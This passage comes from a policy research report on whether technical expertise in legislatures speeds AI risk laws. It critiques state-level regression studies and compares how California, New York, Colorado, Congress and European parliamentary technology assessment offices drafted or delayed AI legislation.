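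The last column of the table shows each coefficient as the change in the odds when a state's Squire score rises by 0.1, which is nearly half the average score.

| Outcome | Coefficient on the Squire index (standard error) | Change in odds for a 0.1 rise (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First AI law | 3.45 (4.53) | +41% (−42% to +243%) |
| Any AI law | 0.47 (3.27) | +5% (−45% to +99%) |
| AI bill introduced | 5.58 (3.41) | +75% (−10% to +241%) |
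| How far bills got | −2.117 (1.181) | −19% (−36% to +2%) |

None of the four results meets the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. The estimate for a state's first AI law suggests that better-staffed legislatures act sooner, but the true effect could be anything from a large fall in the odds to more than a tripling. The study found no statistically significant effect on timing, but it doesn't rule one out. The negative estimate for how far bills got is significant only at the 10 percent level.

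The estimates are imprecise mainly because there were so few laws. The model has 15 variables but fewer than 27 first laws to explain, because the 27 laws include more than one each from Colorado and Illinois. A common rule of thumb calls for about ten events per variable, or 150 here. Larger states also tend to have more professional legislatures, so it is hard to tell from the model whether California acted because of its staff or its economy.

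Another problem is that the model controls for the number of AI bills a state has already introduced. If good staff help a state pass a law sooner by getting bills written sooner, this control removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

The clearest results are that states were less likely to pass AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators didn't want voters to think they were promoting technology that destroys jobs. But unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. The inflation figure is national, so it is the same for every state in a given year, and its apparent effect could come from anything else that changed in 2021 and 2022. States where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers had about nine times the odds of passing a first AI law, but the result is significant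 only at the 10 percent level. Neither the share of residents with a degree nor income per person made a detectable difference.

The article's estimates for professionalism don't support the Niskanen Center's claim, in its introduction to an interview with Parinandi, that institutional capacity is one of the things that shape state AI policy. In the interview, Parinandi called the study "already dated" because the data stop in 2022, and said legislators were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem. The list of bills was last updated in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

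### Which legislatures introduce the most AI bills?

More professional state legislatures seem to have had more AI bills after ChatGPT's release. *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) ranked 43 states by legislative professionalism, using Squire scores, and counted the AI bills in their 2023 and 2024 sessions with keyword-search software. California, New York and Massachusetts, all under Democratic control and among the four most professional, had many. North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho, which had less professional legislatures under Republican control, had one each.

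Several states don't fit the pattern.

| State | Rank for professionalism | Rank for AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 6th | 13th |
| Texas | 24th | 7th |
| Virginia | 33rd | 5th |

Langehennig's comparison has no controls, and professionalism is correlated with party control. Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures, and Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional. A legislature that sits all year also introduces more bills on every subject, so a fairer measure would be the share of its bills that concern AI.

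Langehennig treats a high bill count as a sign that a state moved first, but admits that the measure is blunt. It can be misleading. Idaho had only one AI bill in 2023–24, but in 2019 it became the first state to pass a law on AI tools that assess whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. Utah's legislature is among the four least professional in Langehennig's ranking, yet MultiState.ai places the state fifth for major AI actions of all kinds, with 14, just behind New York and Illinois.

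In the Brookings study, Denford and colleagues also explain why some states had more bills than others, using the 385 bills they had found, at least one from every state. Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, sorts states by whether they have certain conditions, such as a young population or a Democratic governor, and looks for combinations shared by the states with many bills. Unlike a regression, it doesn't estimate how much each condition adds.

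They found two combinations that went with many AI bills: a young population with voters who lean Democratic, and high income per person with a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington had both. Nevada and Virginia had only the first, and Massachusetts and Connecticut only the second. States with few AI bills leaned Republican, or had older populations along with either lower incomes or a Republican governor.

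Denford and colleagues conclude that AI legislation needs both the ability to act and the political motivation to do so. Their results don't quite support this, because the first combination doesn't require a rich state, and they write elsewhere that either ability or motivation can be enough. They may mean only that a serious shortage of either one holds a state back, which is more plausible.

Their measure of ability is a bigger problem for anyone interested in staff. They use a state's income and poverty rates to infer whether its government has the administrative capacity to regulate AI. New Hampshire counts as a high-income state, but its legislature is one of the four least professional in Langehennig's ranking. The finding that ability matters therefore shows that richer states introduce more AI bills, but not whether their legislatures employ anyone who understands AI.

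### Which bills become law?

Kim's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), has the most encouraging result for advocates of better staffing. Kim collected the full text of over 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and used logistic regression to test which factors were associated with passage. Bills were more likely to become law in states with greater institutional capacity and more people working in technology. They were also more likely to pass when they had more cosponsors and when the sponsor's party controlled both the legislature and the governorship.

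The dissertation's abstract doesn't define institutional capacity, which could mean a Squire score, staff numbers, session length or a state's budget. Only some of these would support hiring. Even if it means staff, the finding is about a bill's chance of passing, so it doesn't show that states with more capacity passed their first AI law earlier.

Kim also found that bills were less likely to pass in states with larger economies, while Parinandi and colleagues found that these states were more likely to adopt AI laws. Both can be true if the larger states introduce many more bills. Suppose a large state passes five of 100 AI bills and a small state passes one of four. The pass rate is 5 percent in the large state and 25 percent in the small one, but the large state has five times as many laws and quite possibly passed the first one.

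Kim's result on capacity is harder to reconcile with the negative estimate for how far bills got. That estimate combines introducing a bill with advancing it, because a year without any AI bill scores 0. Professional legislatures also produce many bills that die in committee, and these might lower their average. The negative result could also be chance, since it isn't very surprising that one of four versions of the model reached the 10 percent level.

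### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they don't measure the same things.

| Study | Period | What it explains | How it measures capacity | Result for capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | 2018–2022 | Year of first AI law, bills introduced, how far bills got | Squire index | No clear effect, except a weak negative one on how far bills got |
| Langehennig | 2023–2024 | Number of AI bills | Squire index | More bills, with exceptions and no controls |
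| Kim | 2017–2025 | Whether a bill passed | "Institutional capacity" | Bills more likely to pass |
| Denford and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Many or few AI bills | State income and poverty | More bills, usually alongside Democratic politics |

In the early data, the parties divided less over AI than over other subjects, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall. In 2026 the party gap in whether states passed AI laws at all was small. Brennen found that 69 percent of states where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers had passed an AI law by July, compared with 61 percent of those where Republicans did. The two parties worked on similar subjects, such as companion chatbots and health insurers' use of AI to make decisions.

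Federal pressure also influences state AI laws, and it has little to do with staff. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, but the order exempted some subjects, including child safety. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. Brennen thinks the order may have discouraged some states and pushed others towards the exempted subjects. A study that compared the two years without accounting for the order could easily mistake its effect for a change in the states' abilities.

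### Early laws that don't last, and laws that states copy

In a model of first adoption, Colorado counts as the earliest state because it passed the first broad AI law in 2024. But the legislature delayed that law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new version mostly requires companies to give notice and disclose information, and it doesn't start until January 2027, so Colorado wasn't early if judged by when rules begin to apply. Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025, but a count of laws leaves it out because the governor vetoed it.

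Legislative calendars also affect which states appear to act first. A part-time legislature that adjourns in spring has to pass its AI bills by then. California had not enacted any AI laws in 2026 by 1 July because its long session was still running. A professional legislature can respond to an accident in almost any month, but in an ordinary year it may pass laws later than a legislature that meets for 60 days. Few of the event history model's yearly observations would capture this difference, though it could matter a good deal after a serious accident.

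Technical staff matter less in states that can copy an earlier law. New York amended its law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to match California's closely, and Illinois used the same template and added outside audits. Drafting was therefore much easier for an aide in Illinois than for one in California. If this is typical, technical staff speed up the first law of its kind more than later ones, and a regression across fifty states would underestimate their value because it gives the copies the same weight as the original.

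The evidence that states copy each other's AI laws is mixed so far. Kim compared the wording of bills and found that states mostly reused their own earlier text and copied little directly from each other from one session to the next. Parinandi and colleagues found no sign that a state was more likely to act once a neighbour had. But Parinandi warned in the interview that the usual test can fail when states work on the same idea at the same time, and the data end three years before the first frontier law.

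### What state legislators wanted

In late 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed all 7,355 state legislators and got answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. Even then, 65 percent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 73 percent said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to deal with.

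The willingness to act therefore seems to have existed before ChatGPT, at least among those who replied. Only about 2 percent replied, none of them from California or Texas. Republicans were overrepresented, and legislators who answer a survey on AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. It is also easier to say that regulation should start now than to vote for a specific bill, which can make enemies. The parties agreed much less on what regulation should look like. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal rules, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

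Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of building the government's capacity and expertise in AI. The question was about government in general, but less supportive legislators would presumably also be less keen to hire AI specialists for themselves. If so, party control could explain part of any link between technical staff and AI laws.

Outside experts had broader support. Both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. In Colorado, six academics submitted evidence in favour of a 2022 bill on facial recognition, which won some Republican votes. A 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI had no academic witnesses and passed on a party-line vote. But the academics may not explain the difference in Republican support, because ten insurance associations opposed the insurance bill and the facial recognition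 bill had far fewer opponents.

### The regression that would answer the question

A better study would keep the event history method but count only AI risk laws, and would measure technical staff directly. Its equation would be

log( *h*(i,t) / (1 − *h*(i,t)) ) = *α*(t) + *β* × *T*(i) + *γ* × *S*(i,t) + *δ* × *X*(i,t)

Here *h* is the chance that state *i* passes its first AI risk law in session *t*, if it hasn't already done so. *T* is the number of technical staff per member. *S* covers the other measures of professionalism (other staff, pay and days in session), each entered separately. *X* includes party control, the size of the economy and the number of technology jobs. *α* is a separate term for each session that accounts for anything affecting all states at once, such as a new AI model or a presidential order.

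If *β* is clearly above zero, states with more technical staff pass AI risk laws sooner than similar states with the same number of ordinary staff. The researcher should count only technical staff employed before ChatGPT came out, to exclude anyone hired to write an AI law. The researcher should also leave the number of earlier AI bills out of the equation, because producing bills sooner is one way staff could help.

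Most of the data would take a lot of work to gather. A researcher would need staff lists for fifty legislatures, including their research offices, with each person's training and previous jobs, and nobody seems to have compiled these. The researcher would also have to read the bills to decide which ones address serious harm, and record the dates of the first hearing, first bill and final vote, and the date the rules took effect.

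Even with perfect data, there are too few AI risk laws to show whether technical staff affect when states act. Suppose that half of the states had technical staff in 2022, and that all three states with frontier laws were in that half. If staff made no difference, this would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time (25/50 × 24/49 × 23/48). Two more states from that half would have to pass such laws for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Controlling for party would make an effect even harder to detect, because Democrats control all three states.

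For now, a researcher could use a broader outcome, such as a state's first law that puts duties on private AI developers or users. There were 28 such laws in 2025 alone. The date of the first hearing or the first bill on AI risk would also give more cases. Another option is to compare states by when they started science fellowships, because the states that copied California's programme did so at different times. If AI bills appear earlier in states that already had fellows than in similar states that got them later, the fellows may well be part of the reason, provided the states didn't start their programmes because of AI.

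## What part did technical expertise play in the first AI risk laws?

There are so few AI risk laws that their individual histories are more useful than a regression. California, New York, Colorado and Congress have left enough of a record to compare who raised the risk, who wrote the text, where the technical knowledge came from and what took the most time.

### California borrows its experts

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's first frontier AI bill, is a lawyer who heard about the risks from people in San Francisco, the city he represented. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation worked on the bill, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, that Wiener became interested by talking to people there who were thinking about AI. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favoured the bill, repeats a New York Times report that Wiener had attended "A.I. salons" where young researchers and entrepreneurs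 discussed the technology's future. A senator whose constituents didn't work on AI might have needed a briefing to learn the same things.

Wiener started with an "intent bill", which states a legislator's aims without the detailed provisions. He then looked for organisations that could help turn it into a full bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as co-sponsors, a term that in California can mean outside groups that promote a bill.

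Supporters and opponents of the bill broadly agree that these groups contributed substantially. Astral Codex Ten credits them with many of its specifics. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account, claims that the Center for AI Safety drafted the bill "in all but name". The legislature's staff also worked on it, and the Judiciary Committee's analysis ran to 38 pages, but they were mostly reviewing a text that originated elsewhere.

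SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, passed the California legislature in under seven months even though it relied on outside expertise. Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to turn off models they controlled, and could have been liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

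Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations opposed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), their main complaint was that it regulated how companies develop models instead of the harm that people do with them. OpenAI also argued that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. The bill lost a planned state department, the Frontier Model Division, before a committee vote. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that a board inside an existing agency replaced it. The division would presumably have employed specialists, so the legislature gave up some of the state's future expertise before passing the bill.

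Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, giving a technical reason. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

The narrow scope of SB 1047 probably wasn't the deciding reason for Newsom's veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with the most computing power. SB 53 left out SB 1047's liability rules and shutdown requirement, and those duties on companies probably mattered more to him than the scope did. His defenders could reasonably reply that a narrow scope misleads people less in a law that mainly asks for disclosure, because such a law promises less protection. If the duties did matter more, better technical advice for Wiener wouldn't have saved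 SB 1047.

### The governor's panel

On the day of the veto, Newsom said he would take advice from a group of experts. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state Supreme Court judge who then ran the Carnegie Endowment. They published their final report in June 2025.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on how to put SB 53 into practice, traces the law's approach to that panel. To avoid acting too early or too late, the panel proposed letting companies design their own safety practices, since they hold much of the technical knowledge. Companies would have to publish those practices, and the government would have ways to check them.

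Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing. He added the transparency rules that summer, after the panel reported. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, co-sponsored the bill and said it built on the panel's insights and turned companies' voluntary commitments into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The order of events suggests that the panel influenced the text, but its effect on timing is harder to judge. The veto set California back a year, and the panel's work took up about nine months of it. If Newsom would have vetoed any strong bill in 2024, the panel probably sped things up by giving him a version he was willing to sign. If he mainly wanted to put the decision off, the panel gave him a respectable way to do it. In a release about the veto from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Calvin called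 the bill urgent because catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly".

The resulting law requires much less than SB 1047 would have. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, supports its light touch, but he writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies by publishing a bare framework that describes its safety practices in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to make the company disclose more.

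California also didn't keep all of its borrowed experts. Cuéllar, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic. Another of its writers went to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires, so the state kept some of the expertise, though in an agency rather than the legislature.

### A computer scientist in the New York Assembly

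New York is the clearest case of technical expertise inside a state legislature. Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member from Manhattan, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025 with Senator Andrew Gounardes, a lawyer. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at the data company Palantir.

Having a technically trained member, Bores, was not enough to make New York's legislature act before California's. His bill came a year after Wiener's and covered much of the same ground, including written safety plans and reports of serious incidents. It moved through the legislature faster, in about three months compared with almost seven. Bores's knowledge may have helped, but he could also learn from California's long debate, and New York's legislature normally finishes its work in June.

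Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, six months after the legislature passed it, on condition that lawmakers amend it. The version they had passed would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version, which follows California's law, drops that ban and takes effect in January 2027.

The bill lost its strongest rule after it left the legislature, despite the sponsor's degree. New York did keep something of its own, since its Department of Financial Services has some power to write detailed rules. Those rules might make it harder for companies to satisfy the transparency requirements with a vague document. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as rigorously as a federal agency could.

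Bores may still be the reason New York has a frontier law at all. Most states don't have one, and a bill like this needs a member willing to spend a year on it. But a member can care that much about AI without a computer science degree, as Wiener did.

### Colorado passes a law that never takes effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with a different danger, AI systems that discriminate against people in decisions about things like jobs, housing and loans. Colorado's legislature normally sits for 120 days a year. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, introduced the bill in April 2024, and it passed about four weeks later, on the last day of the session.

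Colorado could act that fast because much of the thinking had happened elsewhere. Legislators from dozens of states had been meeting since 2023 to agree on common definitions and approaches for AI laws. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, led the group, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that takes corporate funding, helped run it. Rodriguez's bill closely resembled the one Maroney was promoting in Connecticut. Maroney's bill passed the Connecticut Senate but died in the House that same spring, after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. The two states had much the same text and expert help, and their governors' attitudes seem to explain most of the difference in outcome.

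Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado law on 17 May 2024 but wrote that he had reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025. In a special session that August, they postponed the law to the end of June 2026, and they replaced it before then. Bullock describes the replacement, SB 189, as less onerous and friendlier to business.

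One explanation for the Act's replacement is that a part-time legislature borrowed a law it didn't understand well enough. The original Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the impact of their systems, but there was little agreement about how to test an AI system for bias. Technical staff might have spotted that problem in April 2024, before the vote. The other explanation is that companies disliked the expensive duties and had two years to lobby against them. The replacement drops the costlier duties, which fits both explanations because the hardest duties to define were also expensive.

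Colorado's experience may also show that outside expertise helps least after a bill passes. An interstate group can supply a draft, but it can't answer every question that local businesses, agencies and the governor's office raise in the two years after the vote. A permanent adviser in the state capitol could have tried to answer those questions.

### Congress has an expert and still no law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. He chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, which published 66 findings and 89 recommendations in December 2024 (McKenzie 2026, *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*). In January 2026 he was still describing his Great American AI Act as forthcoming. He and Lori Trahan released a draft on 4 June 2026, nearly 18 months after the task force reported.

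Much of that time went on preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. Congress considered blocking state AI laws twice in 2025, first in the summer budget bill and then in the annual defence bill, and removed the language both times because members of both parties objected. Obernolte supported the summer attempt, which Bullock says would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". He then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption in return for federal rules.

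Trahan, who isn't a technologist, wrote that she decided to support the bill because of Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026 that had unprecedented abilities to attack computer systems. The announcement seems to have persuaded her quickly, after Obernolte, despite his technical expertise, had failed to do so in months of trying.

The draft that they wrote has 45 sections, and many of them cover subjects such as schools and labour statistics. The main provisions on catastrophic risk are these:

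| Provision | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Federal regulator | Give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and turn it into a regulator |
| Transparency | Require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and facts about each model, and to report serious incidents |
| Audits | Have licensed outside organisations regularly check whether each company's safety measures are adequate |
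| State laws | Block for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model |

Bullock found that some of the federal draft's transparency language comes almost word for word from SB 53. The draft's audit provisions are more original. Illinois already requires audits, but companies there choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The federal draft would let CAISI license auditors, revoke their licences and write rules on conflicts of interest. These provisions look like the work of people who had studied the weaknesses of the state laws, although the public record doesn't show which of them were in Congress.

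The draft had gaps too. Bullock couldn't tell from it what would happen if an auditor found a company's protections inadequate. He also thought the whistleblower section was too narrow, because it protected only employees who report a violation of federal law, and a company could create a serious danger without breaking any law. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both problems. Publishing a draft is another cheap way to get expertise, since outside specialists will read it for free.

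Preemption was the most controversial part of the draft. Its definition of "development" includes fine-tuning, further training that adjusts how a model behaves. Several states have child safety laws for companies that operate chatbots, but a company may only be able to comply by changing how it trains the model. Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its stated subject, so a federal law about catastrophic risk could override some of these child safety laws. To foresee this, an aide would need to know both how courts read preemption clauses and how companies train chatbots. Obernolte probably understood the training better than almost anyone else in Congress, so the breadth of the clause may have been intentional.

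On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill from the same framework. It kept the transparency rules, audits and incident reports and would set a uniform national standard for them, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, said that comments from researchers and advocates had improved it. The House sent it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action after that.

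By early December there were three rival proposals, none of which Congress had passed. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that she was still talking to Obernolte but that he had not formally signed on to the new version. The other two, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, also leave stronger state laws in place.

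A shortage of draft bills doesn't explain Congress's inaction on AI risk. In September, Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-regulate", and President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", Roll Call reported. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he didn't see a solution that would get a vote. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure that Congress might plausibly have passed before the November elections was about electricity costs.

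### The executive moves first

The Trump administration opposed new laws but acted on AI risk itself. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock writes that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether. The White House had already issued an order for voluntary testing led by the National Security Agency. On 29 September AI companies signed an accord of voluntary commitments with the President, and the administration later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

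The President could act sooner than Obernolte because he didn't need a majority in two chambers. Technical expertise doesn't seem to explain the difference. The executive branch employs far more technical specialists than Congress does, but they didn't give the government much warning. Bullock says it was apparently caught by surprise in June and had to improvise with powers that nobody had designed for AI. The resulting voluntary accord is less secure than a law, because a later President can abandon it much more easily.

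### The cases side by side

| | Who raised the risk | Who wrote the text | Where the technical knowledge came from | Main cause of delay | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Wiener, after talking to people in San Francisco | Wiener and outside groups, later drawing on a governor's panel | Outside groups and academics | Governor's veto | SB 53 in force since January 2026 |
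| New York | Bores | Bores and Gounardes, then largely California's wording | The sponsor, then California | Six months of negotiation with the governor | RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado | Rodriguez and an interstate group | Rodriguez, using ideas and wording from the group | The interstate group | Postponement and replacement after the law passed | 2024 Act replaced; new law starts in January 2027 |
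| Congress | Obernolte's task force, then the Mythos announcement | Obernolte and Trahan, partly from SB 53 | Obernolte and outside commenters | Dispute over state laws, and party leaders' opposition | No law, three rival proposals |

In all three states, a governor had more influence than any lack of knowledge on whether and when strong rules would apply.

### Was it enough to borrow?

Drafting in these cases depended on people who understood AI, but the legislatures rarely employed them. California relied on advocacy groups and then academics. Colorado relied on a group of legislators from other states. New York, Illinois and Congress copied from California. This weakens the claim that a legislature must build its own expertise before it can act on AI.

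One drawback of relying on outside groups to help write a bill is that critics can use a group's reputation against it. Pirate Wires attacked SB 1047 partly by pointing out that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the same grant-maker that critics of the Horizon fellowships complain about. A neutral support agency would have been harder to attack, but, like OTA, it would probably have left the drafting to members.

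Companies can also lend legislatures expertise. Anthropic has given lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when they pose an imminent and catastrophic risk, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* puts the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A legislator who receives this draft needs an adviser they can ask how anyone could show, before a model's release, that it was likely to kill 50 people and not 20. Anthropic may have a good answer, but a legislature that relies on companies to draft its bills shouldn't also rely on them to find the problems in those bills.

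In-house staff may therefore be more useful for checking borrowed text than for writing it. The contrast between SB 53 and the Colorado Act slightly supports this. An expert panel shaped California's SB 53, which is in force and has spread to other states, while Colorado rushed its law through in a month and never applied it. But SB 53 also places much lighter requirements on far fewer companies, which might explain equally well why it lasted.

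### Do technically trained members agree with each other?

The few members of Congress with training relevant to AI disagree about how to respond to it, though people who want more scientists in Congress sometimes assume that members who understood AI would agree.

Obernolte wanted audits together with preemption. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree who co-chaired the House task force with him, joined Nathaniel Moran on a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, began studying for a master's degree in machine learning while in office. His SAFE AI Act would go furthest by letting CAISI limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities. It would also let states adopt stronger protections, and his co-sponsor Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not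 a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Bores wanted a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

Members without technical training hold roughly the same range of views. Schiff, a lawyer, wants to license advanced models, and Trahan accepted preemption in June but no longer did by December. Party seems to predict a member's view of state laws better than a degree does, since Obernolte is the only Republican among the four members with technical training. Party isn't a perfect guide, though, since Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, co-sponsors the SAFE AI Act partly because it leaves room for her state's own safeguards.

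Technical training doesn't settle the argument over state laws, which is mostly about who should have power and how much to trust companies or state governments. But the four trained members all think that the most capable models need some binding rules. Johnson has said that concerns about AI wiping out humanity are overstated. Technical training may make members more likely to believe the warnings, even if it doesn't settle what they should do next. The pattern could also be a selection effect, since these four are well known on AI because they wrote bills about it.

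### What four cases cannot prove

The cases come from places where somebody introduced a serious bill. They leave out every legislature that did nothing, with or without technical staff, so they cannot show whether expertise makes action more likely.

The cases also aren't independent. New York copied California, so the two states don't give twice as much evidence as one would about what kind of text legislatures choose. The same few events, such as the release of ChatGPT and the announcement of Mythos, influenced several of the cases.

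Accounts of who wrote AI risk bills exaggerate the part played by outsiders. Advocacy groups want credit for successful bills, and their critics want to show that the groups have sinister influence. Committee aides usually don't talk about their work in public. A staffer who fixed half of SB 1047's definitions would probably not appear in any of these accounts, and neither would one who talked a member out of a bad AI bill before it became public.

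## Have parliaments with technology assessment offices regulated AI earlier?

Several European parliaments set up offices modeled partly on the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and kept them after Congress closed OTA. If in-house expertise leads to earlier laws, we would expect these parliaments to have regulated AI earlier.

The offices work together through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network, which now has 23 members. Lord Kennet, who chaired the British office's advisory board, proposed the network in 1990, according to *Cross-European Technology Assessment*. Some members are permanent parliamentary committees, some are units of parliamentary staff, and some are independent institutes. *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* associates the European offices of the 1980s and 1990s with a stronger interest in involving the public than OTA had.

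### Three offices that survived

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, from its German initials) serves the lower house of parliament. An institute in Karlsruhe has run it since 1990 under a contract that the Bundestag puts out to tender every five years. The Bundestag's research committee controls it through a group with one member from each party, which meets about monthly. The group works by consensus and prepares every decision, from the choice of topics to the acceptance of finished reports. In 2024 and 2025 the office finished eight large studies, six short ones and 18 ten-page profiles of emerging technologies (TAB, 2026).

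The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) dates from 1989. It is a small team inside Parliament, helped by doctoral students on placements of a few months. It mainly produces four-page briefings, which outside experts review. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, it briefed members on how far people can interpret a machine-learning system's decisions.

The European Parliament's STOA panel, made up of its own members, commissions studies from outside researchers. According to an older EPTA description, eight committees appoint its 24 voting members for terms of two and a half years, and its secretariat is in the Parliament's research service. STOA took up the risks of advanced AI early, publishing four essays in March 2018 on whether people should fear AI. The computer scientist Peter Bentley treated the worst fears as myths, while the mathematician Olle Häggström wanted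 policymakers to take them seriously.

All three offices had published on AI, or could have, well before most legislators cared about it. The German office's work is the easiest to trace from request to result.

### The German study of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Bundestag's research committee asked for a study of it 72 days later, on 10 February 2023, with a special focus on education, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023). The committee published the study on 21 April and discussed it in public with outside experts five days later, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023). Publication came less than five months after the launch, slightly sooner than the six months that Transformer reports for Germany. TAB took 70 days to produce the study, while OTA took almost nine months to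 produce its study of lie detectors.

Steffen Albrecht, a researcher at the office, explained in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023) how language models work, what they get wrong, and how they were likely to affect business, health care, journalism, law and schools. He thought it appropriate for the state to set the conditions for developing such models. He considered the most urgent needs to be more transparency about training data and model behaviour, some way to recognise AI-generated text, and protection of users' data.

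Albrecht said he aimed more to raise questions for further study than to offer concrete policy options, because the technology was so new. The risks he covered were mostly false information, fraud, discrimination and cheating in exams. He mentioned the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models only in a footnote. He pointed to the AI Act that the EU was already negotiating, and asked whether existing laws could fill any gaps until it took effect. The technical background would have been useful to a member who wanted a law against catastrophic AI risk, but very little else he wrote would have been.

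In its report on 2023, TAB lists the study's results as the hearing, wide press coverage and 8,862 downloads, more than for any other TAB publication that year. The speed of the work also encouraged the office to offer short studies regularly. The report doesn't mention a bill or an amendment, and no German law on AI seems to have come from the study.

Even the Bundestag's hearing wasn't early by international standards. Committees in both chambers of Congress held hearings on AI seven weeks before it, on 8 March 2023, with no OTA to help them, though the German members probably had a better-informed discussion. Austria's parliament got a six-page briefing in May 2023, ÖAW's *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), written partly by the Karlsruhe institute that runs the German office. Two months earlier, a motion in the Austrian lower house had called on the finance minister, rather than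 a parliamentary office, to commission a study of ChatGPT's effects on consumers (Nationalrat (2023)).

### When the office is slow

The ChatGPT study was an exception. The first deepfakes, realistic fake videos and recordings made with AI, appeared in 2017, but the Bundestag's committee didn't hear the results of a study on them until December 2025. By then the EU had adopted labelling rules for deepfakes, and American states with far fewer experts had passed dozens of deepfake laws.

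The study closest to AI risk is about whether AI and biotechnology together could help people make biological weapons. Members commissioned it in 2024 or 2025, and TAB still listed it as unfinished in May 2026.

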